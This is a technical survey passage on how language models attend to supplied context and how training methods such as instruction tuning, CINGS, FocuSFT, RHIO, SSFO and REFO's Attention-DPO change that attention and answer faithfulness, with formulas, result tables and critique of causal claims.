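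HotpotQA marks which sentences are evidence. On the other datasets, any sentence that contained a correct answer counted as evidence. Attention in the second half of the layers separated evidence from other sentences with an AUROC of 85 to 93 on three datasets, and 69 to 73 on TriviaQA, where many sentences contain an answer and the model needs only one. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention in the first quarter of the layers reached an AUROC of only about 60 on HotpotQA, so averaging over all layers would weaken the signal.

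One HotpotQA question asked which South Australian city includes the home suburb of the cricketer Walter Giffen. According to the passage, he was born in Norwood, which was described elsewhere in the passage as a suburb of Adelaide. The model answered "Norwood". Liu and colleagues then used the model's attention to choose the most important sentences, placed markers around them in the prompt, and asked again, and the model answered "Adelaide".

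Across HotpotQA, the markers raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 58.9% to 68.5%, while marking the entire passage raised it only to 60.7%. The model had therefore located useful evidence on its first reading without fully using it. But the study compared evidence sentences with other sentences and did not test whether the evidence sentences received enough attention. The markers may have worked by increasing attention to those sentences on the second reading. That would fit the DySCO result that a few heads can locate a fact while the rest of the model gives it too little weight.

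In other cases, attention is almost the same whether the model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a particular word. When the pull toward the forbidden word was strong, average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 whether or not the model obeyed. Attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. These averages over all heads could hide a difference in a few important ones, but on their own they do not help predict whether the model will follow the instruction.

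### More attention on wrong answers

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, August 2026) reports a case where more attention is associated with worse answers. The study gave ten models with 3 to 70 billion parameters prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, but many models answered no when X was false because they checked whether X was true instead of whether the user believed it. When the prompt told them not to check facts, their average accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% across four verbs of belief.

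This resembles a knowledge conflict. The user's statement is a short supplied context, but the models answer a question about its content from parametric knowledge. If more attention to the context always made answers more faithful, the models should have attended to the statement more when they answered correctly.

For false claims, all ten models put a larger share of their attention on X when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. The researchers measured this share at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began to answer, and averaged it over all heads and layers. In Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, it was 0.071 for wrong answers and 0.038 for right ones. In Llama 3.3 70B, it was 0.016 and 0.011. The difference remained significant in the same nine models after the researchers controlled for the length of the claim.

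To test whether this attention caused the errors, they lowered the attention scores from the answer to the claim. They tried four strengths on 50 questions, chose the best for each model, and tested it on the remaining questions. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, averaged over true and false claims, rose from 73.9% to 82.4%. When they asked the same model whether the claims were true, its accuracy fell only from 80.7% to 79.6%, so the intervention had not simply made it say yes more often. But no other model gained more than about one percentage point, and Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell from 40.1% to 37.7%.

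In most of these models, the extra attention may result from the error rather than cause it. A model that has already processed the question as a request for fact-checking has to attend closely to the claim. A claim's obvious falsehood might also cause both the extra attention and the correction in some cases. But the intervention blocked only the direct path from the answer to the claim, and Nguyen and Salim note that other tokens in the prompt already contained information about the claim. The weak results therefore do not rule out a larger causal role for attention.

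The models may have attended to the wrong part of the context. The words "I believe that" settle the question, while the content of X matters only for confirming that the statement and the question mention the same claim. If so, the study is compatible with the finding that more attention to the evidence helps, because most of the evidence is in the words around X, and X itself is a distraction. Suppressing attention to X helped Llama 3.1 8B, which fits this interpretation.

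The researchers did not measure attention to "I believe that", so the study does not show that a higher share of attention on X came at the expense of those words. Most of a model's attention usually goes to sinks, and the increase could have come from there. X is also relevant, because a model that ignored it completely could not tell whether the question repeated the user's statement. The models may have attended to a relevant part of the context and used it for the wrong task.

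The same thing could happen with an ordinary document. To reject a passage's claim that the United States declared war on Taiwan, a model has to read the claim and compare it with what it learned in training. It could then attend more to the passage when it gives the unfaithful answer "Germany" than when it gives the faithful answer "Taiwan", and anyone relying on a measure such as context attention mass would wrongly conclude that "Germany" was based on the passage.

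## How training changes attention to context without an attention loss

Most training methods have no attention term in the loss, but they still change where a model attends. Supervised fine-tuning usually adjusts the query and key matrices along with all the others, so attention to the supplied context can rise or fall as a side effect of learning to write the desired answers.

A comparison of attention before and after training, such as the one for REFO, cannot show that a shift in attention improved the answers, even if they improved at the same time. Training may also have changed the value vectors, so that the same attention passes on more useful content, or weakened the feed-forward layers that favor parametric knowledge. The shift can also result from the new behavior, since a model that has learned to quote the passage has to attend to the words it is copying. A direct test would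 restore the old attention weights in the trained model and check whether the gain disappears, or train the model with its queries and keys frozen.

### Context-parametric inversion

Instruction tuning helps turn a base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on a broad mix of instructions and good responses. This should make the model better at using context the user supplies. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) checked this by using passages that contradict known facts to test models repeatedly during instruction tuning.

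Goyal and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on TULU, a general instruction dataset. The share of answers that followed passages about fictional world events rose from 40% to almost 90% early in training, then gradually declined. On MemoTrap, the share of correct endings rose from 40% to 70% before it fell, while the model's average score on standard tests of mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension kept improving. They call this rise and fall context-parametric inversion. They also found it in Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and with two other instruction datasets. Telling the models to prioritize the context did not prevent it.

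They tested two simple explanations for the decline on Llama-2-7B with Alpaca, another instruction dataset. The first was that the model had memorized facts that contradicted the test passages. They removed the 5% of examples that named countries or capitals and tested the model on false capitals, but the decline remained. The second was that too few examples included a context. They kept only the 30% or so that did, and the decline still remained. It also appeared when they trained on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word.

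They favor the explanation that many training examples include a context the model does not need. If the question is which country Lionel Messi plays for and the context is an overview of his career, the model can answer from parametric knowledge. They call an example context-critical if the model could not produce the answer without the context. When they removed the 25% of examples whose answers were easiest for the model to predict without the context, the decline almost disappeared on Alpaca and disappeared on SQuAD. This is good evidence that the choice of training examples causes the decline.

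To explain why the effect reverses during training, they analyzed a transformer with one layer and one attention head. A simplified version shows the idea. Suppose the head divides its attention between the context (weight α) and the subject of the question (weight 1 − α), and the model chooses between the correct answer and one alternative. Let c measure how strongly the context's value vector favors the correct answer, and let s measure the same for the subject. The probability of the correct answer is p = σ(αc + (1 − α)s), and a small training step changes the context's attention score in proportion to

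α(1 − α)(1 − p)(c − s).

Training therefore moves attention toward whichever token better predicts the answer, and the factor 1 − p makes this change smaller as the model assigns that answer a higher probability. The invented numbers below cover one example that needs the context and one that the model can already answer without it.

| Attention on context (α) | Example | c | s | p | Push toward context |
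|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Needs the context | 6 | 0 | 0.953 | +0.071 |
| 0.5 | Answer already known | 3 | 5 | 0.982 | −0.009 |
| 0.9 | Needs the context | 6 | 0 | 0.996 | +0.002 |
| 0.9 | Answer already known | 3 | 5 | 0.961 | −0.007 |

At first, the example that needs the context pulls attention much more strongly than the other example does, so attention moves toward the context. At α = 0.9, the model has nearly learned that example, and the other example pulls attention back toward the subject, even though its context also supports the right answer.

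Goyal and colleagues prove a reversal of this kind for their one-layer model with the value matrix frozen. The proof covers the first two training steps, at a suitably chosen learning rate. A large first step can overshoot the best balance between context and subject, so the proof illustrates a possible mechanism but does not fully explain a gradual decline in a large model. They also prove that adding memorized facts without context increases the push toward the subject. If the value matrix can change, the model starts to memorize the answers to context-critical examples, which makes the context less necessary for them too.

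Llama's attention to the context, averaged over all layers, rose and then fell during training on Alpaca. This matches the theory, but the researchers don't claim that it shows causation, noting that in a deep network, attention to the subject may also carry information from the passage.

Goyal and colleagues came closer to a causal test with a remedy that trains only the query and key matrices, which determine where the model attends. This improved context reliance on some tasks but could hurt scores on standard benchmarks. The improvement could come from better attention or from preventing the value matrices from memorizing new facts. The researchers attribute the lower benchmark scores to the second effect. Adding altered passages to the training data also helped, but only on tasks similar to the added examples.

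How much context reliance a model has lost by the end of training also depends on how the false information is presented. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models from three families. The instruction-tuned models followed terse false context much less often than the base models did, but both kinds followed it 88% to 100% of the time when it was a coherent passage with supporting evidence. Rejecting an unsupported falsehood may be sensible, although it counts as unfaithful by the definition used here.

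### Attention under a chat template

Instruction-tuned models normally receive prompts in a chat template, which marks some of the text as the user's and some as the assistant's. Adding or removing the template changes the model's behavior without changing its weights. Wang, Bai and colleagues used this to study how instruction tuning had changed eight open models in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024).

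On needle-in-a-haystack tests, most of the instruction-tuned models made more errors than their base versions. They made substantially fewer errors without the chat template, so they had not lost the ability to find the needle. The template also reduced attention to the user's text and raised attention to the assistant's text in every model. The researchers measured this in one head from a middle layer, which they chose because it gave the user's text the most attention without the template. Some of the fall may come from this selection, because a head chosen for its high score in one condition tends to score lower in another.

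They then tried to reverse the shift. In one head per layer, they reduced the attention to everything except the user's text and rescaled the weights to sum to 1. The table shows recall (the share of expected keywords that appear in the answer) on the needle test and scores on two reading tests.

| Model and test | With template | With template and steering | Without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, needle | 99.17% | 99.35% | 99.75% |
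| Llama-2-13B-Chat, needle | 92.07% | 93.75% | 95.78% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, QuAC | 22.20 | 22.20 | – |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, QuAC | 18.60 | 19.00 | – |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, DROP | 44.22 | 44.16 | – |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, DROP | 46.20 | 45.84 | – |

Steering recovered about a third of the lost recall in the smaller model and almost half in the larger one, even though the researchers had chosen its strength using the same needle test. It barely helped on QuAC, which also requires finding sentences, and slightly lowered scores on DROP, which requires arithmetic or sorting with facts from the passage. The fall in attention therefore seems to cause part of the problem, at least in simple retrieval. Wang, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that it may not fully explain the bias.

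One training method uses attention to choose which examples to mark. A model that has already had instruction tuning processes each training response, and the method measures how much attention the response gives to the user's text in the head that attends to it most. If the amount exceeds a threshold, the method adds a special marker to the instruction. Ordinary fine-tuning on these examples, with a loss that scores only the words of the response, then teaches the model to give the user's text more attention when the marker is present. With the marker, models did better on tasks that depend on the context than after standard fine-tuning, and about as well on general tasks.

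### Training with the context present

If examples that do not need the context teach a model to ignore it, one alternative is to include a relevant passage in every example. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) does this with a method called CINGS, which places the passage directly before the response and computes the loss only on the response. The model is therefore trained to write the response given the passage, but not to generate the passage itself. The comparison model trains on the same 29,000 instructions and responses without the passages.

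The table shows accuracy when both models have a passage at test time. NQ-Conflict is a set of questions whose passages contradict known facts.

| Base model | Average of 11 datasets, standard → CINGS | NQ-Conflict, standard → CINGS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 → 59.2 | 54.1 → 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 → 61.5 | 60.7 → 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.2 → 66.5 | 58.2 → 71.0 |

Training with passages also changed attention. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, reports which part of the text each answer token attended to most. In the Llama 3.1 model trained without passages, 23.6% of answer tokens attended most to the passage and 51.1% to the model's own answer. In the model trained with passages, 60.6% attended most to the passage and 31.7% to the answer.

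This difference is large, even though the loss did not directly reward attention to the context. But the measure records only which part of the input gets the most attention, so a small shift in attention could change the result for many tokens. The passage also appeared in the same place at test time as in CINGS training, whereas the comparison model had never seen a passage during fine-tuning. Some of the extra attention may reflect familiarity with that format.

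Lee and colleagues also compared each model's hidden states with and without the passage. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.83 for the model trained without passages and 0.55 for the one trained with them. This comparison comes closer than attention does to measuring how much a model uses the passage, because it shows how much the passage changes the hidden states. However, the hidden states can change a lot without changing the answer.

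CINGS may instead improve answers by weakening parametric knowledge. The CINGS model did worse than the standard one when tested without a passage. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* also describes a variant that computes the loss on the passage as well as the response. That variant retained more parametric knowledge but used the passage less, and with Llama 2 it scored 55.8 on NQ-Conflict, compared with 75.1 for CINGS. Both versions were trained with the same passages in context, so the presence of a passage during training cannot explain the whole gain.

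The 2025 work suggests that CINGS models gradually forget some of their original knowledge. In a later experiment, Lee and colleagues trained models on false answers. The models trained without passages forgot more of their original knowledge and memorized more of the false answers than those trained with matching false passages. CINGS models may therefore do worse without a passage partly because they learned fewer new facts during fine-tuning, and not only because they forgot old ones.

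The CINGS results also fit poorly with the account of context-parametric inversion. By that account, training on passages that contradict the model's knowledge should increase its reliance on context more than training on passages that agree with it. But Llama 2 7B scored 75.1 on NQ-Conflict after training on the original passages and 62.6 after training on false ones. The false passages came from GPT-4o and the originals from Wikipedia, so text quality may explain some of the gap. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that training on redundant passages always does harm.

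### Learning to cite evidence

In *LongCrafter*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) improved the training examples in a different way. They used the model GLM-5 to create 2,000 examples from long documents.

1. It matches documents to one of 32 types of task and assembles a long context, which may contain several documents.
2. It extracts passages that could serve as evidence and links the necessary ones in a graph, with each link recording how one passage depends on another.
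3. It writes a question that requires the linked evidence, then a step-by-step answer that quotes the evidence for each step.

After fine-tuning on these examples, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.2% and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 45.7% over three long-context benchmarks. With the best of four other training datasets of the same size, they averaged 39.4% and 40.4%.

To test whether the models located evidence by its content, the researchers placed one relevant document at position 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 among 20 documents. The LongCrafter models found it almost every time at every position. Other models did worse when the document came later, and a version of Qwen trained on the LongReward dataset fell to about 40% accuracy.

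They also measured evidence attention mass, the total attention that each answer token gives to the evidence tokens, averaged over the answer. For layer ℓ and head h, it is

EAM(ℓ, h) = (1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ aₜⱼ, over answer tokens t = 1, …, T and evidence tokens j,

where aₜⱼ is the attention weight from answer token t to evidence token j. They then averaged this over all heads, layers and test items. LongCrafter models had the highest evidence attention mass at every position, including position 20, where the other models had the least.

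Evidence attention mass excludes attention to irrelevant documents, so it suits the question better than context attention mass. But the LongCrafter models have learned to quote their evidence, and copying a sentence requires attention to it. An answer that is mostly quotations would therefore have a high evidence attention mass even if the quotations did not influence its conclusion.

Yuan and colleagues also trained versions without the evidence-based citations, and average benchmark scores fell by 5.3 points for Qwen and 4.1 for Llama. Removing the evidence graph lowered scores by about 12 points in both models, partly because the examples became easier and often flawed. These comparisons measured accuracy but not attention, so they show that the examples matter but not that attention produced the gain.

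### FocuSFT

The methods so far change attention by changing the training examples. *FocuSFT* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the examples the same and changes how the model processes them during training. Pei, Zhen and colleagues argue that when a model trains on long texts, attention sinks take so much of its attention that it learns little from the relevant content.

Their method trains the model at two levels, which they call the inner and outer loops. For each training step, it does the following.

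1. It attaches new low-rank adapters to the feed-forward layers in the top 35% of the model's layers. At the start, they have no effect.
2. In the inner loop, it adjusts only the adapters, taking two gradient steps that make the correct response more probable given the context.
3. In the outer loop, it keeps the adapters in place and computes the usual loss on the same response, then updates the model's main weights.
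4. It discards the adapters, so the finished model runs without them.

In both loops, context tokens can attend to later context tokens as well as earlier ones. Response tokens still attend only to themselves and earlier text. Pei and colleagues expect this bidirectional attention to reduce sinks because the first tokens are no longer the only ones visible to the entire context. After training, the model uses ordinary attention.

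The researchers describe the adapters as a temporary memory that concentrates attention on relevant content. But the adapters are in the feed-forward layers, so they can affect attention only indirectly, by changing the vectors that reach later layers. The inner loop also trains them on the same response that the outer loop then has to predict, so they may store part of that response. A third inner step caused the adapters to overfit the example and made the results much worse.

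Pei and colleagues compared the attention of a normally fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with that of a FocuSFT model on one training example of 4,096 tokens. The share of the response's attention on the context rose from 13.5% to 41.4%, and the share on the first five tokens fell from 30.1% to 0.06%. One example is a small basis for such a precise comparison. The FocuSFT attention maps also show context tokens attending to later ones, which means the researchers made them with the bidirectional attention used in training. Some of the shift may come from the bidirectional attention, and the figures do not show how the finished model distributes its attention in ordinary use.

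They tested accuracy mainly on BABILong, which hides the facts needed to answer a question in a long narrative. They also trained versions with only one of the two changes, which let them see which change was responsible for the results.

| Training method | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 70.2% | 62.6% | 47.4% | 33.2% |
| Bidirectional attention only | 65.4% | 57.6% | 46.0% | 33.0% |
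| Inner and outer loops only | 82.4% | 72.6% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| FocuSFT, with both | 84.4% | 72.8% | 57.6% | 42.8% |

FocuSFT beat standard fine-tuning by 9.6 to 14.2 percentage points. The two loops account for most of this gain at every length. Bidirectional attention on its own reduced performance, probably because the model trained with one kind of attention and then had to use another. Adding it to the two loops contributed between 0.2 and 3.8 points.

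Pei and colleagues attribute the disappearance of the sink to bidirectional attention, which contributed little to accuracy. They report the rise in attention to the context, from 13.5% to 41.4%, only for the full method, so it is unclear whether the version with the two loops alone also attended more to the context. If that version kept its sinks and low attention to the context, most of the improvement in accuracy happened without the change in attention that is supposed to explain it. Measuring attention in all four versions, with ordinary attention switched on, would help settle this.

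BABILong and most of the other tests measure long-context accuracy, not faithfulness in a knowledge conflict. The gains were largest on questions that require several facts, but accuracy on single-fact questions fell from 57% to 52% at 16,000 tokens.

### Training on answers from masked heads

Two other methods use attention heads to create training data. The first, RHIO, comes from *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*. It is based on the idea that models need to see realistic mistakes to learn to avoid them, and that a model without its retrieval heads makes such mistakes.

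The researchers first masked up to 100 retrieval heads in Llama 2 models and had the models write paragraph-length answers from documents. Faithfulness fell substantially as more of these heads were masked, while masking random other heads had no significant effect. The resulting errors were similar to those the models ordinarily made, mostly incomplete or invented information.

RHIO then works in three stages.

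1. It masks the top 100 retrieval heads and has the model write unfaithful answers to the training questions.
2. It fine-tunes the model, with all its heads working, on both faithful and unfaithful answers. One special marker comes before each faithful answer and another before each unfaithful one, so the model learns to produce either kind on request.
3. When the model answers a new question, it computes scores for the next token after each marker. The final score is 1.2 times the score with the "faithful" marker minus 0.2 times the score with the "unfaithful" one.

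The last stage resembles context-aware decoding, with the two markers supplying the contrast.

GroundBench combines five datasets whose documents contain enough information to answer the questions. A checking model judged whether the documents supported each statement in the answers. RHIO raised Llama-2-7B's average faithfulness score from 73.0 with ordinary fine-tuning to 82.4, about the same as GPT-4o's 82.3, and raised Llama-2-13B's from 74.4 to 83.8. Both models gained 9.4 points, which the paper reports as relative gains of 12.84% and 12.59%.

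Some of the improvement may have come from leaving out content. On three of the five datasets, both models' answers matched the reference answers less well after RHIO. On one of them, the 7B model's answers covered 42.1% of the reference claims, down from 47.9%. A model can raise its faithfulness score by omitting statements it cannot support, which is useful to a point but makes the answer less complete.

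The random-head control shows that retrieval heads matter for faithfulness before training. It does not show that the trained model uses those heads more, or that their errors make better training data than errors from another source. The final scores also include the effect of the special decoding stage, so they don't measure training alone.

*From Interpretability to Performance* applies the same idea in RetMask, which masks retrieval heads to produce worse answers and trains the model away from those answers. Neither method sets a target for the attention weights, because the masked heads are used only to generate text. A model could learn to prefer the better answers by attending more to the passage, or by changing its value matrices or feed-forward layers while its attention stayed the same.

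## Preference training weighted by attention to context

Unlike these methods, *REFO* (2026) puts a measurement of attention into the loss. Wang, Tang and colleagues trained three models by direct preference optimization and weighted each training example by its lookback ratio, which compares the average attention per context token with the average per generated token. They call the weighted loss Attention-DPO. They also trained the same models without the weight, which makes the paper an unusually direct test of whether attention in the training objective makes answers more faithful.

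### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in May 2023. Many groups were then struggling to reproduce reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on the subject. That older approach first trains a reward model r(x, y), which scores an answer y to a prompt x. It then trains the language model π to maximize

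E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, KL measures how far the new model has moved from that copy, and β sets the cost of moving. DPO removes the need for a separate reward model in three steps.

1. The best possible model for this objective has a known form, π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1.
2. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
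3. A standard model of human choice puts the probability that people prefer answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ at σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). The Z(x) terms cancel.

Training then makes the observed preferences as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is

L = −log σ(βm), where m = log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)).

The margin m measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Suppose that before training, a model given the altered passage assigns a probability of 0.2 to the preferred answer, "Taiwan", and 0.6 to the rejected answer, "Germany", and that training changes these to 0.4 and 0.3. The margin rises from 0 to 1.39. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626.

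The loss depends only on the margin, so training can make the preferred answer less probable. If "Taiwan" fell to 0.1 and "Germany" to 0.05, the margin would be 1.79 and the loss would be even lower. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and its effect depends on which words gain the probability that both answers lose. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often sharply increases the probability of "Yes".

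### SSFO

Preference training needs pairs of answers, which usually come from people or from a stronger model. *SSFO* (2025), by Tang, Wang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on REFO, has each model write its own pairs. The model answers a question once with a passage and once without it. Training treats the first answer as preferred and the second as rejected, with the passage in the prompt for both. The model thus learns to avoid the answer it would give from memory when it has a passage.

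The method used 643 to 966 pairs per model, and about 500 were enough for 85% of the improvement. On NQ-Swap, the share of responses containing the passage's answer rose from 73.5% to 81.2% for Llama 3 8B, from 79.4% to 84.2% for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 67.8% to 86.7% for Mistral 7B.

During training, the probabilities of both answers fell, as in the second Taiwan example. Tang and colleagues argue that this displacement is harmless here because the lost probability goes to words that fit the passage. In their analysis, the log-probability of a word z changes in proportion to

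W(z) · (W(c) − W(p)),

where W(z) is the vector the model uses to score z as the next word, c is the word the passage supports, and p is the word from memory. A word gains if its vector resembles that of "Taiwan" more than that of "Germany". On MemoTrap, the probability of the requested ending rose after training while that of the memorized ending fell, with a correlation of −0.58 between the two changes.

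A variant called SSFO-λ encourages displacement by multiplying the rejected answer's term in m by a constant λ of 1.3 or 1.5. It beat plain SSFO in 10 of 12 comparisons (four short-answer tests on three models). The researchers had tried a range of values for λ on three of the four tests, so some of the gain may come from tuning. Neither version uses attention weights.

### REFO's training loop

REFO starts with the same kind of pairs, then adds a filter and a second source of pairs. It runs for five rounds, each using 1,000 questions and passages from MS MARCO, a large collection of real search queries.

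1. The current model answers each question with and without the passage. The answer written with the passage is the preferred one.
2. A separate model, HHEM-2.1-Open, scores how well the passage supports each answer. REFO drops pairs in which the preferred answer's lead is below a threshold, which rises from 0.2 in the first round to 0.4 in the third. It sorts the rest so that training starts with the largest leads.
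3. Preference training on these pairs produces a new model.
4. The new model and its predecessor both answer with the passage in the prompt. The newer answer is preferred and the older one rejected, and the same scorer filters the pairs with thresholds of 0.1 to 0.3.
5. Training on these pairs produces another model. REFO does steps 4 and 5 up to twice per round and stops early if the model's evaluation score does not improve.

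In one example, the question is how to copy pictures from a computer to an SD card. The answer written with the passage starts, as the passage does, with switching off the camera and removing its memory card. Without the passage, the model starts with connecting the card to the computer.

The filter checks only the difference between the two answers' scores, so the preferred answer may still be poorly supported. A pair with scores of 0.4 and 0.1 would pass a threshold of 0.2, even though both scores are low. Pairs of answers from a newer and an older model also become less useful as the two models become more alike. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) finds that the training signal from DPO vanishes when the preferred and rejected answers are too similar. REFO's thresholds remove pairs with similar scores but may leave few pairs to train on.

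Wang and colleagues tested these parts by removing them. Without the newer-against-older pairs, Llama and Mistral improved more slowly and reached lower final scores. Removing the scorer as well made progress slower and less stable for Llama and Qwen. The filter did not help Mistral, and the researchers suggest the thresholds may have left it with too little data.

### Attention before and after training

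The idea for the attention weight came from measurements on NQ-Swap, where the average lookback ratio was higher after training. In one item, season 4 of the television series *Chicago Fire* has 775 episodes, according to the passage. When Llama 3 8B continued the answer "Chicago Fire season 4 contains", its lookback ratio was 0.45 before training and 0.75 after.

Both versions of the model had the same opening words in this item, so answer length cannot explain the difference. Length could explain part of the average difference, because the ratio tends to rise as an answer gets longer. The paper does not specify whether the models processed identical answers or wrote their own in the comparison of averages.

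Wang and colleagues also cite a theoretical analysis in an appendix, which the conference version does not include, of how DPO can raise attention to relevant tokens. A one-head model like the one Goyal and colleagues analyzed supports the general idea. With one-word answers, let gⱼ measure how strongly the value vector of token j favors the preferred answer over the rejected one. Increasing the attention score sⱼ then changes the margin at the rate

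∂m/∂sⱼ = αⱼ(gⱼ − ḡ), where ḡ = Σ αᵢgᵢ.

DPO therefore raises attention to tokens whose g, the degree to which they favor the preferred answer, is above the head's current attention-weighted average. Suppose the head gives 0.2 of its attention to "Taiwan" in the passage, with g = 3, and 0.8 to the question, with g = −1. The average g is −0.2. The rate is 0.2 × 3.2 = 0.64 for "Taiwan" and 0.8 × (−0.8) = −0.64 for the question, so attention moves from the question to "Taiwan".

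This makes it plausible, though not inevitable, that attention will rise even without an attention term in the loss. The push is small when αⱼ is close to zero, so training does little to make a head that ignores the passage start attending to it.

### The Attention-DPO loss

For each preferred answer, Attention-DPO averages the lookback ratio over all layers, heads and generated tokens. It then divides by the average for the whole dataset to get a relative ratio R. An answer with R = 1.1 has a lookback ratio 10% above average. The loss is

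L = −log σ(βm · Rᵏ),

where k is 3 for Llama and Mistral and 7 for Qwen. The rejected answer's attention plays no part. With k = 3, a relative ratio of 1.1 multiplies the margin by 1.33 and a ratio of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.73. With k = 7, the factors are 1.95 and 0.48.

If R is treated as a constant, each training step pushes the margin upward with a strength of

βRᵏ · σ(−βRᵏm).

At the start of training m is 0, so the strength is βRᵏ/2. With k = 7, this is about four times as large for the example with R = 1.1 as for the example with R = 0.9. The table shows how the strengths, in multiples of β, change as the margin grows.

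| βm | Ordinary DPO | R = 1.1, k = 7 | R = 0.9, k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

Early in training, Attention-DPO gives more weight to examples where the model already attends to the passage than to examples where it neglects it. If faithful answers involve more attention to the context, as the researchers hypothesize, this weighting would favor the pairs with the most trustworthy preferred answers. That rationale makes more sense than correcting neglect, for which the weighting seems backwards.

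Later in training the order can reverse, because the example with R = 0.9 needs a margin about four times as large as the one with R = 1.1 to reach the same loss. Long training would therefore eventually push the neglected examples further. REFO trains in short stages on at most 1,000 questions per round, so the early behavior may matter more.

The lookback ratio is also an imperfect measure of an answer's faithfulness. Chuang and colleagues found that their detector worked best when some heads counted for faithfulness and others against it, but REFO averages all heads equally. The ratio also depends on the lengths of the answer and the passage, so Attention-DPO may partly weight examples by length.

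Wang and colleagues cite *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) to support giving each example its own β. The comparison is apt, because multiplying the margin by Rᵏ is the same as replacing β with βRᵏ. But Wu and colleagues found that a separate β for each example made results worse. They mixed pairs of similar answers with pairs of very different ones and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the one marked as preferred in the dataset.

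| Share of very different pairs | Fixed β | β set per example | β set per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.17% | 49.18% | 57.68% |
| 40% | 29.15% | 16.82% | 34.92% |

They attribute the harm to outliers, which received extreme values of β. Their β depended on the margin, not on attention, so the result does not show that Attention-DPO must fail the same way. But raising R to a high power also exaggerates outliers. With k = 7, a relative ratio of 1.3 gives a factor of 6.3, while a ratio of 0.7 gives 0.08.

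### Whether the loss rewards attention

The paper does not specify whether gradients pass through R, which affects what the loss optimizes. If the training software treats R as a constant, the loss does not directly reward attention to the passage. R only changes how much the model learns from each example, and any rise in attention is a side effect, as in ordinary DPO.

If gradients do pass through R, the model can also reduce the loss by changing R itself. The relevant derivative is

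∂L/∂R = −βmkRᵏ⁻¹ · σ(−βRᵏm).

At the start of training this is zero because the margin m is zero. Once the margin is positive, a higher R lowers the loss, so training encourages attention to the passage, whereas a negative margin discourages it. In both cases, R can change without any change in the answers.

If the software recalculates the dataset average in the denominator of R as the model changes, doubling every lookback ratio leaves every R unchanged, so the loss does not reward the model for attending more to all passages. It would do so only if the average were fixed in advance. ProbeRAG's loss, by contrast, directly rewards attention to marked tokens.

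### Results with and without the attention factor

The table compares REFO with ordinary DPO and REFO with Attention-DPO (Att-REFO). Each score is the percentage of responses that contain a reference answer.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 90.08 → 88.22 | 84.77 → 87.61 | 87.84 → 88.50 |
| MemoTrap | 80.19 → 79.28 | 58.68 → 57.78 | 54.75 → 42.73 |
| NQ-Open | 92.02 → 91.64 | 86.67 → 91.94 | 91.90 → 89.53 |
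| SQuAD | 93.30 → 92.90 | 93.60 → 93.90 | 95.30 → 93.90 |
| ConFiQA, one step | 93.40 → 92.02 | 89.05 → 91.02 | 91.30 → 91.12 |
| ConFiQA, several steps, one false fact | 78.55 → 77.78 | 65.08 → 69.60 | 69.45 → 75.80 |
| ConFiQA, several steps, all false | 74.03 → 74.13 | 43.18 → 50.38 | 69.80 → 73.28 |

The attention factor gives the better score in 10 of the 21 comparisons: six of seven for Qwen, three for Mistral and one for Llama. The average change is +3.0 points for Qwen and −0.8 for each of the other two models. Without its 12-point fall on MemoTrap, Mistral would have gained about one point on average. MemoTrap has no passages, so that fall is weak evidence about faithfulness to a document.

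The strongest evidence that the factor helps comes from the harder ConFiQA questions, where Qwen and Mistral gained between 3.5 and 7.2 points. Llama's scores on those questions hardly changed.

Qwen is also the only model with k = 7. A stronger factor may work better, or Qwen's lookback ratios may vary less and need a higher power to have any effect. The paper calls k specific to each model but does not explain how the researchers chose it or report results for other values. If they chose it using these tests, part of Qwen's gain would come from that selection.

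Adding the attention factor lowered every model's score on FollowBench, which tests how well models follow increasingly demanding instructions. Llama fell from 2.81 to 2.64, Qwen from 2.92 to 2.87 and Mistral from 2.58 to 2.31. All three ended slightly below their scores before any REFO training, so the paper's conclusion that the method preserves or improves instruction following holds only without the factor.

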